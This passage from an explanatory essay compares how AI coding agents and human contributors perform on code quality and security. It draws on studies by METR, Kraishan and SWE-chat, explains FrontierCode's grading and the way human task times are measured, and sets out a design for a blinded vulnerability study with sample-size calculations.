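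Field data is more favourable to agents, though it covers older ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by five commercial agents with human ones on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. Simple text patterns flagged a possible security problem in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and larger changes have more room for problems. Within 90 days, projects reversed 6.1% of the accepted changes by Codex, 14.5% of those by Devin and 11.5% of those by people.

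By contrast, *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that commits (saved sets of changes) written almost entirely by an agent introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone.

The two studies used different detectors and different kinds of project. Kraishan looked only at public projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, where contributors may give agents only small, well-defined jobs. Neither study assigned tasks at random, so developers may have given agents easier or riskier work than they did themselves. The 3.8 figure still matters because it is large and describes what happens when people use agents with little supervision, which is common.

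### Code that passes and code that a project would accept

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an experiment with 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple ReAct harness, with the project already installed and the grading tests hidden.

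The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, one per task, and judged that none could go into the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four included too few tests of their own. Three of the four had poor or missing documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, two had other quality problems and one did not implement the main function correctly.

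None of the 15 solutions was acceptable, but the true share of acceptable solutions could still be as high as 18% at the usual 5% threshold. The agent's set-up was also basic, and METR notes that prompts written for the project might have closed part of the gap. Both projects have unusually strict standards. For a comparison with people, the larger weakness is that no one reviewed human solutions in the same way, so it is unknown how many of those the same readers would have rejected.

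In a larger study by METR (2026), four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without knowing who had written each one. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. As a check, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them.

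That 68% measures how strict and inconsistent the reviews were, and METR used it to adjust the models' scores:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{share of the model's patches accepted}}{\text{share of human patches accepted}}.$$

If 34% of a model's patches are accepted, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. On average, adjusted scores were 24 points below the models' scores on the automatic tests. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even after the adjustment.

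The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on 47 human patches. By a rough calculation, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from 55% to 81%, so the model with 34% of its patches accepted could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

METR stresses that the conditions were not equal. An agent submitted one version and could not respond to comments. The human patches were final versions, and human contributors can usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR also helped the models by deleting leftover debugging files from their patches and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

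Many of the rejections were for code quality problems that a round of comments could probably fix. Others were more serious, because the maintainers found that the patch did not solve the problem or broke other code. The benchmark had counted those patches as full successes because they passed its tests.

A better-matched study would compare the agent's and the contributor's first versions before review, then compare them again after one round of comments. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for today's agents is unknown.

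FrontierCode grades solutions partly on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Cognition had maintainers write the criteria for tasks in their own projects, and the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. The others, such as readability, are weighted. A solution that meets every blocker and 70% of the weighted criteria scores 70%, while one that fails any blocker scores zero.

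The blockers can cover more than correct behaviour. The grader runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the problem. It can limit which files the agent may change and by how many lines. If a correct solution uses a different function name from the official one, a language model adapts the tests to it, which would have prevented the pylint fault described earlier. Another language model checks style against the maintainer's instructions. To check the criteria, each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution and wrote four solutions meant to score at different points from 0 to 100%.

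Cognition's launch results cover only models, so Claude Opus 4.8's 13.4% on the hardest tasks doesn't show whether an experienced contributor would do better, or by how much. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, so humans would be unlikely to score 100%.

### How long the work takes a person

Time horizons depend on a human measurement too. In the data that Kwa and colleagues used, the time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts by people with relevant skills, and for some tasks without a successful attempt the researchers estimated the time. If three people succeed in 40, 60 and 150 minutes, the task's time is

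$$\sqrt[3]{40\times 60\times 150}\approx 71\text{ minutes}.$$

The ordinary average would be 83 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest person than the geometric mean does. A fourth person who gave up after four hours would not count. Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up.

The people METR timed were skilled but new to the task. A maintainer already knows where the relevant code is, how to run the tests and which solutions the project has tried. The same repair might take a maintainer one hour and a capable newcomer three, so its rating on the scale could depend on whom METR timed.

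This affects how to read METR's 18 issues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% success rate on these issues, which averaged 1.3 hours, seems consistent with its time horizon of about an hour, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence. The 1.3 hours were maintainers' times, and newcomers would probably have needed longer. Those hours also included tests and documentation, which the hidden tests did not check. These two differences affect the comparison in opposite directions.

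An agent starts each run with no memory of earlier work on the project, so the time a newcomer would need is a closer comparison than the time a maintainer would need. The comparison is imperfect because the model may have seen the project in training if it is public. If a company wants to know whether an agent could take over its maintainers' work, the maintainers' time is the right comparison, and the agent should have the project's notes and history.

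### A design for one question

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether frontier agents introduce more vulnerabilities than experienced contributors do. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

The evaluator takes 20 open issues from each of 11 projects, 220 in all. None has an accepted fix yet, so neither the models nor the programmers can look one up. Each issue involves code where security matters, such as handling passwords, files or input from strangers, and the maintainers expect a fix to take no more than four hours. Engineers who will not take part in the comparison write the functional tests and the exploits in advance.

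| | Contributors | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 44 people, each with at least ten accepted changes in the project, working without AI | The agent that did best on a separate development set |
| Context | The issue, the repository and the project's guidelines | The same |
| Tools | Editor, compiler, tests, public documentation | Command line, compiler, tests, public documentation |
| Budget | Four hours at $100 an hour | Up to $400 |
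| Feedback | Own test runs and one round of review | The same |

Each contributor does five randomly assigned tasks in a project they know. The agent does every task three times, and the evaluator averages the three results, since taking the best would give the agent two extra tries. Some of the existing code will be insecure. The evaluator leaves it unchanged, because contributors face it too, but records its location so that the analysis can check for the copying that Sun and colleagues found.

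The review round needs a reviewer who is not also a grader. The evaluator keeps the versions from before and after the review, and the graders grade both. If the agent's first version has more flaws than the contributors' but the revised versions have equally many, a company that reviews all its code would draw a different conclusion from one that doesn't.

Before grading, a program removes the authors' names and commit messages and applies the project's standard formatting. Two security specialists independently examine each change, try the prepared exploits and look for other flaws. A third settles disagreements. The specialists count a vulnerability only if they can exploit it or agree on how an attacker would. Because AI-written code can have a recognisable style, they also guess whether a person or an AI model wrote each change. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding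 has failed and the report should state this.

The evaluator also adds a few changes with known flaws without telling the specialists. If the specialists find 80% of these flaws, a measured flaw rate of 10% suggests a true rate of about 12.5%, provided they miss flaws equally often in both groups.

For the sample size, the formula used earlier to compare harnesses also works here, since both sides attempt the same tasks. Rearranged, it gives

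$$n\approx 7.8\,\frac{d}{D^2},$$

where $d$ is the share of tasks on which the two sides have different outcomes and $D$ the smallest difference worth detecting. With $d$ = 20% and $D$ = 10 points, $n$ is about 157 tasks. A careful person tends to be careful on all five tasks, so those five results carry less information than results from five different people. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the evaluator has to multiply by $1+(5-1)\times 0.1=1.4$, which gives 220 tasks.

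The contributors' time would cost up to $88,000. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 would take four times as many tasks, about 880, and cost up to $352,000.

The report should give every outcome, because a change that doesn't work can hide a difference in security. Here is one possible result.

| Outcome | Contributors | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Works, no vulnerability found | 75% | 80% |
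| Works, but vulnerable | 10% | 14% |
| Does not work | 15% | 6% |

The agent introduced more vulnerabilities than the contributors, but it also produced more working code in which the graders found none. Among the working changes, 15% of the agent's and 12% of the contributors' are vulnerable. Per task, the agent's rate is 4 points higher, with a 95% interval from about 3 points lower to 11 points higher, so the study would not have shown that the agent is less secure than the contributors, or that it is as secure. The report should also include the severity of each flaw, the cost and time for both, the agent's exact configuration and the results from before the review.

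To compare typical output, an evaluator would draw tasks at random from everyday work and choose models, harnesses and settings in proportion to their use. The human group would be ordinary developers, and the graders would examine the code that projects accepted after their usual review. The evaluator would also have to decide whether human code includes code written with AI help. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents every day at work, so a group working without AI would no longer represent normal practice.

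Vulnerabilities are rarer in everyday work, so this version needs a much larger sample. If the true rates were the 4.6% and 2.9% that Kraishan's patterns flagged, detecting the difference would take about 2,000 changes from each group.
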